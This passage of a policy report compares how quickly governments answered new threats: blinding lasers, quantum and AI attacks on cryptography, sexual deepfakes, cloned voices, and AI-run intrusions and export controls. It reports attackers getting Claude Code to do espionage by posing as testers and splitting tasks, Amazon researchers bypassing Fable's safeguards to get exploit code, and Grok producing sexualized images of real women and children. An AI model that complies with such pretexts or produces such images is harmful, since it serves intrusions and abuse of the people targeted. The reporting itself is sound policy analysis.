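The main business of the same Vienna conference was landmines, and on those the delegates failed to agree. They reconvened twice in 1996 and produced restrictions that many governments thought too weak, so a separate group of countries negotiated a full ban in 1997. There was overwhelming evidence that landmines had been killing civilians for decades, but armies had millions of them in store and plans that relied on them, while almost nobody had yet built a plan around blinding lasers. The laser ban demanded little of armies partly because it came early, as Collingridge's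 dilemma would predict. If governments had waited until lasers had blinded soldiers, they would have been asking armies to give up a weapon already in service.

No one can yet say how many people the protocol saved from blindness, and the number may be small. This case has by far the shortest lag of the three, and is also the one where the sceptics can most plausibly argue that little was at stake.

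### A method without a machine

Much of the encryption on the internet relies on calculations that are easy in one direction and very hard in reverse. RSA, a widely used public-key system, uses multiplication. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers instantly, but no ordinary method can recover the primes from a 617-digit product fast enough to be useful. Elliptic-curve systems rely on a different one-way problem.

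In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method for solving both problems quickly on a quantum computer. For RSA, it turns the search for prime factors into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for instance:

1. Pick a number that shares no factor with 15, such as 7.
2. Divide successive powers of 7 by 15 and note the remainders: 7, 4, 13, 1, and then 7 again. The pattern repeats every four steps.
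3. Raise 7 to half of that, the second power, which gives 49.
4. Take the numbers on either side, 48 and 50. The largest factor that 48 shares with 15 is 3, and for 50 it is 5. These are the primes.

With a 617-digit number, an ordinary computer would never finish step 2. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1. It can process a vast combination of powers together and reveal the length of the pattern.

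Shor proved that the method would work on a quantum computer, which did not yet exist. Nobody has broken a real key this way, so by a strict reading of the definition there is still no demonstration date. The lags below start from 1994 instead, because governments had a credible warning from that year.

### How far away the machine is

Physical qubits make frequent errors, so a code-breaking machine would combine many of them into each reliable "logical" qubit. Estimates of how many physical qubits the machine would need have fallen quickly.

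| Year of estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RSA, 2,048-bit key | About 20 million | 8 hours |
| 2025 | RSA, 2,048-bit key | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| March 2026 | Elliptic curve, 256-bit key | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| October 2026 | RSA, 2,048-bit key | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

The first three rows come from the survey by Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues (2026), *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications*, and the last from Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*. The last figure is not directly comparable with the others because it assumes a machine built from "cat qubits" that would suffer one of the two main kinds of error only about once a century. Nobody has measured anything close to that rate. If those errors came about once an hour, the same machine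 would need around 45,000 qubits. Most of the paper's authors work for Alice & Bob, the company developing cat qubits. *Brace for impact* (2025, since updated) cites an even lower estimate of about 13,000 atoms for a slower kind of machine.

The best machines of 2026 have roughly 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, according to *Quantum Horizon* (2026). That is still far below all these estimates, but the gap has shrunk, mainly because theorists lowered the requirement, and they can do that again without warning.

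Experts disagree about when a code-breaking quantum computer might be built. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, by Mosca and Piani, surveyed 26 of them. Their average answers put the chance at 28% to 49% within ten years and 51% to 70% within fifteen, depending on how one interprets the replies. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson warned in April 2026 that hardware specialists now expected such a machine around 2029, according to *Aaronson Warns* (Ivezic, 2026).

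### Mosca's inequality

A spy doesn't need the machine today. He can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it when the machine arrives, a tactic known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Michele Mosca, the mathematician who co-wrote the survey, devised a simple test for whether an organization is moving fast enough. Let *x* be the number of years its data must stay secret, *y* the years it needs to switch to new encryption, and *z* the years until a code-breaking machine exists. It has a problem if

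*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose data must stay secret for 10 years, switching to quantum-resistant encryption takes 8 years, and a quantum computer able to break current encryption is 15 years away. Data encrypted just before the switch is complete would need to stay secret until year 18, three years after that computer arrives.

Messages sent between year 5 and the end of the migration in year 8 are at risk, because they still use the old encryption and must stay secret for ten years, while the machine arrives in year 15. A spy who recorded a message sent in year 7, for example, could read it two years before its secrecy period ends in year 17. People often summarize this result by saying that the data is already exposed, but a message sent today must stay secret only until year 10. To protect the later messages, the organization has to start now and also cut its migration from eight years to five.

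The answer depends on *z*. If the machine arrives in three years, as Aaronson's warning suggests it might, any message recorded in the past seven years will become readable while it still needs to be secret, and no migration can prevent that. If it arrives in ten years, an organization that takes four years to switch will still expose the messages it sends during those four years. Nobody knows *z*, but an organization can calculate the latest safe starting date for each guess. For long-lived secrets such as medical records, many of those dates have passed.

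### Eight years to choose new codes

NIST, the US standards agency, opened a public competition for replacement codes in December 2016. These codes, called post-quantum cryptography, run on ordinary computers but rely on mathematical problems that no known quantum method can solve quickly. Teams around the world submitted designs, and NIST invited everyone else to try to break them.

Researchers broke several of the candidate codes, including two advanced ones, Rainbow and SIKE, in 2022. A laptop was enough to break each. These failures did not harm the public, because nobody yet depended on the codes, and they are a good argument for having started early. NIST published its first three standards in August 2024, seven years and eight months after opening the competition. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of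 points in hundreds of dimensions.

Publishing a standard doesn't make anyone use it, so the US government has also set deadlines. An earlier federal plan aimed to finish the switch by 2035. On June 22, 2026, the White House's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) brought that date forward for the government's most sensitive systems, excluding national security systems. The systems it covers are to use post-quantum methods for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031. The order also calls for a rule that would hold government contractors to the new standards by the end of 2030. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new equipment for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027.

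The extra year for signatures makes sense because an attacker needs a working quantum computer before forging them, whereas harvesting already puts key exchanges at risk. Signatures are also harder to replace. Żarski and colleagues conclude that organizations can already switch key exchange at little cost, since common software such as OpenSSL and Java supports it, but that switching the methods used to prove identity remains difficult, especially for small devices with slow radio links. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, reported in October 2025 that post-quantum key exchange protected more than half of the traffic it handled from human users. By contrast, *Quantum Horizon* examined the twenty largest cryptocurrencies and found none that had fully switched.

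### The weaknesses that AI found

The government was still preparing for quantum computers when AI began finding weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 28, 2026) described two attacks found with its model Claude Mythos Preview. One was on a simplified version of AES, the standard method for encrypting stored data and messages. The other seriously weakened HAWK, a signature scheme that had survived two rounds of a later NIST competition. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Neither attack affected a system in use.

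The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought a new ability to break public-key codes could hardly come at a better time. The world was already replacing its codes, so the new ability would expose bad replacements before everyone relied on them.

In November Anthropic produced a quantum attack on the family of lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Outside cryptographers reviewed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) and found that, against the actual standards, it needs vastly more computation than older attacks that were already infeasible. Even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would fall far short. The attack matters because it shows that security grows more slowly than experts believed when designers enlarge the lattices in a particular way, and because someone may improve it. The reviewers advised organizations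 to keep migrating from the old codes, which are much easier for a quantum computer to break, but to combine codes built on different mathematics and make each one easy to replace.

On December 2 the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told the operators of national security systems to speed up their migration at once. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call the same day, as Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. On December 3 NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

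The warning was unrelated to the lattice results, although early reports connected the two. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in other cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the NIST post-quantum standards. Both companies now plan to move their systems to post-quantum codes by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

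They have not said which codes are weak. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects some informed guesses. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, infers from the NSA's advice that the common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who says he was briefed, advises people to assume that the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. Neither has confirmation from the companies or the government. Specialists interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but also recommended moving quickly.

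### Buying time with secrecy

Withholding the details gives defenders a head start but leaves them unsure what to replace first. A hospital with old equipment cannot tell whether its codes are affected before it spends its budget, so for now it has to treat all older public-key systems as suspect.

A recent precedent suggests that the head start may be short. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), the source of the March estimate in the table, withheld its most efficient designs and offered a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way of showing that the team had the designs without revealing them. The secrecy lasted about three months, until another team published a comparable design in June. An open contest then invited anyone to improve on such work, and by late July the best entry had beaten the contest's reference design by more than half, partly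 with the help of AI.

Anthropic and OpenAI accept that others may find the same weaknesses, and argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. They say they are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. These safeguards may well delay a casual attacker, but they cannot restrict a foreign laboratory that has its own model, so the only lasting defence is to replace the codes.

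This makes the 2016 competition the clearest case in which acting early shortened a delay. NIST began it because of quantum computers, but its results were ready when a different threat appeared, so an engineer who read the NSA's warning in December 2026 could install a finished standard the same day. If NIST had waited for that warning and worked at the same pace, it would have published replacements in about August 2034. Urgency and AI would presumably have sped up the work, but choosing in a hurry would have been risky, given what happened to SIKE and Rainbow.

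### What the three had in common

The table gives the lags in years. None of the three has a confirmed harm date, so none has a harm lag.

| Binding rule | Demonstration lag | Implementation lag |
|---|---|---|
| US gene-splicing guidelines, June 1976 | 2.6 | Under 0.1; 0.5 for the weakened bacteria |
| Blinding-laser protocol, October 1995 | 0.6 from the arms fairs; about 9 from the first call for a ban | 2.8; 13.3 for the United States |
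| US order on post-quantum migration, June 2026 | 31.6 from Shor's method | 4.5 for keys and 5.5 for signatures, if on schedule |

By the usual measure, the quantum response is among the slowest in this report, with a demonstration lag close to the one for ransomware reporting. It may still prove to be the most valuable early action. The public needs the new codes in place before anyone can break the old ones, so a long lag is harmless if the attack takes even longer to arrive.

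In each case, credible technical warnings came from people with no obvious interest in exaggerating. Berg and Cohen were calling for limits on their own work, the Red Cross drew on eye surgeons, and Shor had a mathematical proof. Few groups had to cooperate at first: dozens of laboratories, a handful of governments with laser programmes, and the relatively few organizations that write the encryption standards and software everyone else depends on. Each case also had an existing body that could write the rule. The NIH controlled the grants, the weapons convention had a conference scheduled for 1995, and NIST had been setting encryption standards since the 1970s.

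Those conditions make early action feasible, but they don't guarantee a useful or quick rule. Congress also acted before any attack when it banned undetectable guns in 1988 and the synthesis of smallpox in 2004, but neither law covered most of the problem that followed. Synthetic DNA ordering met all three conditions, and the government was still slow to act.

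## Deepfakes, cloned voices and AI-run cyberattacks

People have used AI to make fake sexual images of real women, to imitate voices on the phone and to break into computer networks. Governments have responded to the three at different speeds. Virginia outlawed sexual deepfakes about 15 months after they appeared, while the US Congress took more than seven years. The US telephone regulator restricted cloned voices 18 days after voters received calls imitating President Biden's voice. The US government has issued one binding order against AI-run intrusions, in June 2026, and lifted it after 18 days.

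The companies that run the websites and AI models often restricted their own products before any government acted. A company can do this within days, but it can lift the restrictions just as fast, and nobody outside the company can make it keep them.

### From a Reddit forum to state law

In the autumn of 2017, a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos in which the performers appeared to be famous actresses. The user had trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, on pictures of each actress's face and used it to replace the performer's face. The news site Motherboard reported on the videos on December 11. Within weeks, someone else had turned the method into a free program for people who couldn't code.

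The deepfake videos that showed the method worked also humiliated real women, so December 2017 is the date of both the demonstration and the harm. With drones and ransomware, years passed between the two.

Reddit closed the forum in February 2018, 13 months before any US state acted, and the videos moved to other sites. In 2019 Deeptrace, a Dutch company that tracked deepfakes, counted 14,678 of them online. It classed 96% as pornography, nearly all of which showed women.

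Virginia passed the first American law against sexual deepfakes in March 2019. The state had banned sharing intimate pictures without consent since 2014, so legislators only had to extend the ban to fabricated or altered ones. Offenders face up to a year in jail. California passed a law that October letting victims sue. Both laws depend on identifying the person responsible, who may be anonymous or abroad. Neither law required websites to delete a video within days of a victim's request.

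Senator Ben Sasse of Nebraska introduced a bill on deepfakes in December 2018, a year after the first videos appeared, but it never came to a vote. At that time, sharing a real intimate picture without consent was not a federal crime either, and a 1996 law protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted. A federal law on deepfakes would have had to settle those older arguments as well.

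### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

In October 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas, made fake nude pictures of her from her social media photographs and shared them. Snapchat removed them almost nine months later, after Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened. In January 2024 fake sexual pictures of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post drew more than 45 million views before the site took it down. Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act that June, and President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025.

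The act makes it a crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. It also requires websites and apps that host users' posts to remove such an image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. The criminal part took effect at once, but platforms had a year to prepare, according to the law firm McNees.

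The Federal Trade Commission began enforcing the removal duty on May 19, 2026. A week earlier, its chairman had written to remind 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of the deadline, and the agency opened a website for complaints (FTC, 2026). Each violation can cost a platform $53,088, according to Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*. The agency also wants platforms to be able to prove compliance. FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) suggests giving each request a number so that victims can track it.

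Platforms must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies, but lawyers do not yet know how much effort that requires, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). A slightly altered copy may not count as identical, so the victim may have to file another request.

Free-speech groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed the removal rules. They pointed out that the act sets no penalty for a false request, so a platform that has two days to decide and faces a fine for wrongly leaving a picture up has a strong incentive to delete lawful ones. Trump gave them an example of possible misuse in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the law himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. The risk of abuse is real, but wrongly removing a nude picture usually does much less damage than leaving a genuine victim's picture online for nine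 months. A penalty for bad-faith requests would answer most of the objection without weakening the deadline.

The act's larger gap is that it covers publishing images but not making them. An app that turns a clothed photograph into a nude one and returns it privately to the user may host no image that anyone could ask it to remove.

### The Grok images

In late December 2025, X began letting users edit any posted picture by asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Many asked it to undress women, and sometimes children, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

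Several governments responded within weeks to Grok's sexualised deepfakes. The Herald's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026) lists most of the official actions in the table, and The Jakarta Post's *Elon Musk's Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualized AI deepfakes* (2026) adds the European order to preserve documents. Days are counted from December 24, when the editing feature appeared.

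| Date in 2026 | Official act | Days |
|---|---|---|
| January 2 | India orders X to take the content down and report back within 72 hours | 9 |
| January 8 | European Commission extends an order to preserve documents about Grok | 15 |
| January 10 | Indonesia blocks Grok | 17 |
| January 11 | Malaysia blocks Grok | 18 |
| January 12 | Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opens a formal investigation of X | 19 |
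| January 14 | California's governor and attorney general demand answers from xAI | 21 |
| January 26 | European Commission opens a formal investigation | 33 |
| February 3 | Britain's privacy regulator opens an investigation; Paris prosecutors raid X's office | 41 |

xAI did not act before governments this time. It first limited image editing to paying subscribers, which cut the numbers but also meant that people could still pay for the service. On January 14 it restricted edits for everyone and blocked images of people in revealing clothing "in jurisdictions where it's illegal", without naming any. By then India had issued its order and two countries had cut Grok off, the first in the world to do so, as Berry (2026), in *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*, reported.

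None of these governments had to pass a new law first. Indonesia cited its anti-pornography laws, and Ofcom used the Online Safety Act of 2023, which lets it fine a platform or restrict its service, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Probed by UK Over Grok’s Thousands of Sexualized Images* (2026). Blocking seems to have had the quickest effect. Malaysia restored access later in January, after X had added safeguards, and the Philippines agreed to do so once xAI had promised to remove the editing tools. The investigations did not by themselves remove any images.

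Regulators also had to review the images to learn whether particular laws covered them. Australia's online safety regulator found that the child-related examples it had reviewed did not meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. It assessed the adult images under a separate scheme for image-based abuse.

At the time of the outcry over Grok, the United States and Britain had both passed relevant laws, but the provisions they needed were not yet in force. X's duty to remove intimate images under the TAKE IT DOWN Act was still four months away. In June 2025, the British parliament had made it an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, but ministers did not bring the offence into force until February 2026, after the outcry.

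### A chief executive's voice

The demonstration date for voice cloning is November 2016, when the software company Adobe showed an audience in San Diego a program called VoCo. A researcher typed new words into the transcript of a comedian's recorded speech, and the program spoke them in the comedian's voice. Adobe never sold VoCo, perhaps because of the alarm it caused, but five months later a Canadian start-up called Lyrebird published convincing imitations of Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's voices.

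The first reported fraud followed in March 2019. The head of a British energy company took a call from someone who sounded like his boss at the German parent company, with the same slight accent, and who told him to send €220,000 to an account in Hungary. He sent it. The company's insurer, Euler Hermes, made the case public. It believed the callers had used AI, but nobody recovered a recording, so the harm date depends on the judgement of a victim and an insurer.

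Prosecutors did not need a special law to charge anyone with that fraud. A rule aimed at cloned voices is more useful for bulk calls, because telephone companies can trace and block them.

### Eighteen days to reinterpret a 1991 law

On Sunday, January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters there received a recorded call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice, telling them not to vote that Tuesday. Steve Kramer, a political consultant working for a rival Democratic campaign, said he had arranged the call without the campaign's knowledge. The magician he paid to make the recording told reporters it took less than 20 minutes. Within a week, ElevenLabs, the company whose software had apparently produced the voice, suspended the account used to make it.

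On January 31 the head of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone networks, proposed treating such calls as illegal. The commission adopted a ruling on February 2 and released it on February 8, according to the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). The ruling took effect that day, 18 days after the calls.

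The commission could do this because it was interpreting an existing law rather than writing a new rule. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 forbids calls to homes "using an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent (Orrick, *FCC ruling determines AI calls are subject to TCPA regulations*, 2024). Congress was thinking of taped sales pitches, but the commission declared that a voice generated by AI is also artificial. It added that a caller can't escape the law by having a live person operate the voice (Inside Global Tech, *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies*, 2024). The commission can fine violators, and people who receive the calls can sue for damages (Brownstein, *FCC Declares AI-Generated Calls Subject to TCPA*).

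The commission had also started early, asking in November 2023, two months before the fake Biden calls, for comments on whether the 1991 act covered AI voices. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024) links the proposal to both the New Hampshire calls and comments from 26 state attorneys general. The calls gave the commission a reason to act quickly on a question it was already considering.

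The FCC (2024) announced that it had made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal, but its ruling did not go that far. *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) points out that such calls remain legal within the limits that already applied to recorded ones. A company may use an AI voice to call anyone who has agreed to it. Political campaigns may make up to three recorded calls a month to a home landline without consent if they identify themselves and let people opt out.

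The ruling did not apply to the companies that sell voice-cloning software, and it was of little use against fraud over internet video. In the same month as the Biden calls, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after joining a video conference in which every other participant was fake. Tennessee passed a law in March 2024 that does apply to some software makers, because it lets people sue over tools whose main purpose is to copy a voice without permission.

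The commission fined Kramer $6 million for falsifying the number the calls appeared to come from, which broke a different law, so his punishment did not depend on the new ruling. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. A week later the Supreme Court held, in a case about unwanted faxes, that trial courts need not follow the commission's reading of the 1991 act. A future defendant may therefore argue that a cloned voice isn't "artificial". That argument would be weak, but an act of Congress covering cloned voices would have left less room for it.

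### An intrusion run mostly by AI

In February 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois reported that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 could break into simple test websites without human help. An agent is an AI model that can use software tools and carry out a series of steps by itself. February 2024 is a reasonable demonstration date for AI-run intrusions, though the test sites were small and had familiar kinds of flaws.

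The first publicly known case of spies leaving most of an operation to AI came in September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 companies and government bodies. The attackers posed as a security firm doing authorized tests and split the work into harmless-looking tasks. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and some of the passwords the model reported finding didn't work.

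Anthropic closed the accounts, warned the organizations it had identified as targets and informed the authorities before publishing its report in November. Some security researchers complained that the report included no technical evidence others could check, and Anthropic is the only source for the estimate of 80% to 90%. The company had good access to the evidence because the attackers were using its model, but it also sells AI for cyber defence.

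The harm date comes from this campaign. Anthropic reported an earlier case in August 2025, in which a criminal used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand ransoms. A person directed more of that attack than of this one. Using the earlier case instead would add about two months to the harm lags.

The report prompted a House of Representatives committee to ask Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify, but it did not lead to a new federal rule. Three months later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, found growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in real attacks. They described an "evidence dilemma" for governments that closely resembles Collingridge's dilemma, except that some of the harm had already happened.

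### Restricting a model before anyone asked

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company decided not to sell it to the public. It gave access only to selected organizations, mainly those that maintain widely used software or critical infrastructure, so they could fix their systems before attackers had a comparable model. No law required Anthropic to restrict access. Since 2024, American developers had let the government test some models before release, but only by agreement, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida.

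The government's first formal response, an executive order, came less than two months later. President Trump had planned to sign an order in late May but postponed it at the last moment, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before other outsiders received it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed version allows 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

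Trump signed the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. It told officials to set up an arrangement within 60 days that would work roughly like this:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the main civilian cybersecurity agency, devise a secret test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director then decides which ones count as "covered frontier models".
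2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on will qualify.
3. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model.
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access, with a preference for protecting critical infrastructure.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. Every step is voluntary for the developer, so the order counts as a first response in the terms used for the other attack methods.

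The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the order leaves open what happens if testers and developers still disagree when the 30 days end. Formally, the developer can go ahead. The Center also doubts that the government has enough people to do the testing, because CISA had lost a third of its staff.

### The export order of June 12

The government used a much stronger power ten days after the order, before the order's testing process existed. The table lists the government's actions separately from the companies' actions.

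| Date in 2026 | Companies | US government |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to selected partners | No rule |
| June 2 | | Trump orders a voluntary access arrangement |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to partners | |
| June 12 | Anthropic switches both models off for everyone | Commerce Department bars all foreign nationals from both |
| June 26 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 only to selected partners | Asks OpenAI for that limit; allows some US organizations to use Mythos 5 |
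| June 30 – July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 with an added safeguard | Lifts the export controls |
| August 1 | | Completes the voluntary framework but does not publish it |

Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use and Mythos had fewer, for trusted partners working on defence. On June 12, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first time a government had caused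 a company to suspend general access to an AI model.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that older and weaker models, including some from competitors, found the same flaws when the company gave them the same tasks. If so, the order did little to hinder attackers, who could use other models, and it deprived people defending their networks of Mythos 5.

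The government has not published the order or its evidence, so outsiders can't check whether officials knew something that Anthropic's account leaves out. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies a 2018 export law as the most likely legal basis. Under that law, the Commerce Department can tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for dealings that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had regularly sent such letters to chip makers about particular buyers in China, but had never used one to cut off every foreigner from a product already on sale.

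On June 26 the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Four days later it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Fable returned on July 1 with a new filter that, by Anthropic's figures, blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

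The emergency order lasted 18 days, which compares well with the limit on liquids in aircraft cabins, which outlasted its emergency by almost two decades. It's less clear that the emergency was real. The government acted before anyone was harmed and got a safeguard, but it might have achieved the same by requesting a fix for one known weakness, without switching anything off. Bove cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Amodei had resisted, so officials may have felt they had already tried a voluntary approach.

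### Voluntary access or an undeclared licence

Critics say that the United States now licenses advanced AI models without admitting it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Democratic-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case. It accepts that no single step amounts to a licence but argues that together the steps do, because a company that has watched the government shut off a competitor's product will not treat the next request as optional. Its best evidence is that OpenAI changed its planned open launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, two weeks after the order against Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". According to an Axios report quoted in the paper, the administration approved a broad launch on July 8.

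The government says companies take part by choice. The June 2 order includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials justified the export controls separately, on national security grounds, and Lutnick described the weeks that followed as cooperation with Anthropic. The order's wording partly supports the government's position, but the disclaimer limits only that section and does not stop the Commerce Department from using a 2018 export law.

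That distinction matters little to a company about to release a model. If it needs the government's approval to avoid a shutdown, it needs a licence in practice, and the critics' description fits June and July 2026 well. However, two companies and six weeks are a small sample, and later events are hard to judge because officials completed the framework on August 1 without revealing its terms, the companies taking part or its legal basis. Protect Democracy, a watchdog group, sued for the documents on September 1 (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The framework was still secret in mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

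The critics disagree about the remedy. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order could become a workable system and should have been mandatory. The James Madison Institute opposes any licensing step, because every later administration would inherit it as a political weapon. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects mainly to the method, which relies on the president's discretion and avoids the usual procedures for making rules and challenging them in court.

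Anthropic's position is closer to Olaizola Rosenblat's. It said on the day of the order that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Large developers can comply with such a process more easily than small ones, so Anthropic has an interest in this view. The process would still be better than a private letter on a Friday afternoon, because with published criteria a company could find out before a launch what would get its model withdrawn, and a court could later decide whether officials had followed them. The Center for American Progress also wants the president to have a temporary power to restrict a model, and concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

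Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models, but it has no power to stop a release. Anthropic says the institute, the US government, private testers and its own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. None found a method that worked across a wide range of tasks.

### The lags

The table gives the lags in years, counted from two starting dates. Both dates are December 2017 for sexual deepfakes. They are November 2016 and March 2019 for cloned voices, and February 2024 and September 2025 for AI-run intrusions.

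| Binding rule | Demonstration lag | Harm lag | Implementation lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia ban on sexual deepfakes, March 2019 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, May 2025 | 7.4 | 7.4 | None for the crime; 1.0 for platforms |
| UK offence of making sexual deepfakes, June 2025 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0.6 |
| US ruling on cloned voices in calls, February 2024 | 7.3 | 4.9 | None |
| US export order on two AI models, June 2026 | 2.3 | 0.7 | None; lifted after 18 days |
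| US law on testing or withholding dangerous models, not yet passed | 2.8 so far | 1.2 so far | Not started |

The ruling on cloned voices came 18 days after the calls that prompted it, but almost five years after the first reported fraud. It is another rule that looks fast or slow depending on the start date.

The export order has the shortest harm lag in the table and is the only rule there that no longer applies. It covered only two named products, so it never applied to spies using other models. As of early December 2026, no federal law requires American developers to have their models tested for the ability to run cyberattacks, or to withhold a model that proves good at them. A few broader laws have related requirements. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including AI-run cyberattacks, and the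 EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce such risks. Neither law requires government approval before release.

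## What made some responses fast and others slow

American agencies often wrote a rule within weeks once something prompted them, but those rules came no sooner than the others when measured from the first public demonstration of the attack. The cases differ mostly in how long officials took to decide that they had to act, and a disaster was only one of the things that made them decide.

### The cases side by side

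For each attack method, the table lists the first binding national rule that followed the demonstration and did more than punish attackers. All the rules are American except the treaty on blinding lasers. The first response can be any official act, including a state law or a law that only punishes attackers. Lags are in years, and a dash marks an undefined entry.

| Method | Demonstration date | Harm date | First response | Binding rule | Working defence | Demonstration lag | Harm lag | Implementation lag |
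|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer drones | Sep 2013 | Oct 2016 | Dec 2015 | Oct 2018 (federal powers) | By Oct 2019 | 5.1 | 2.0 | Under 1 |
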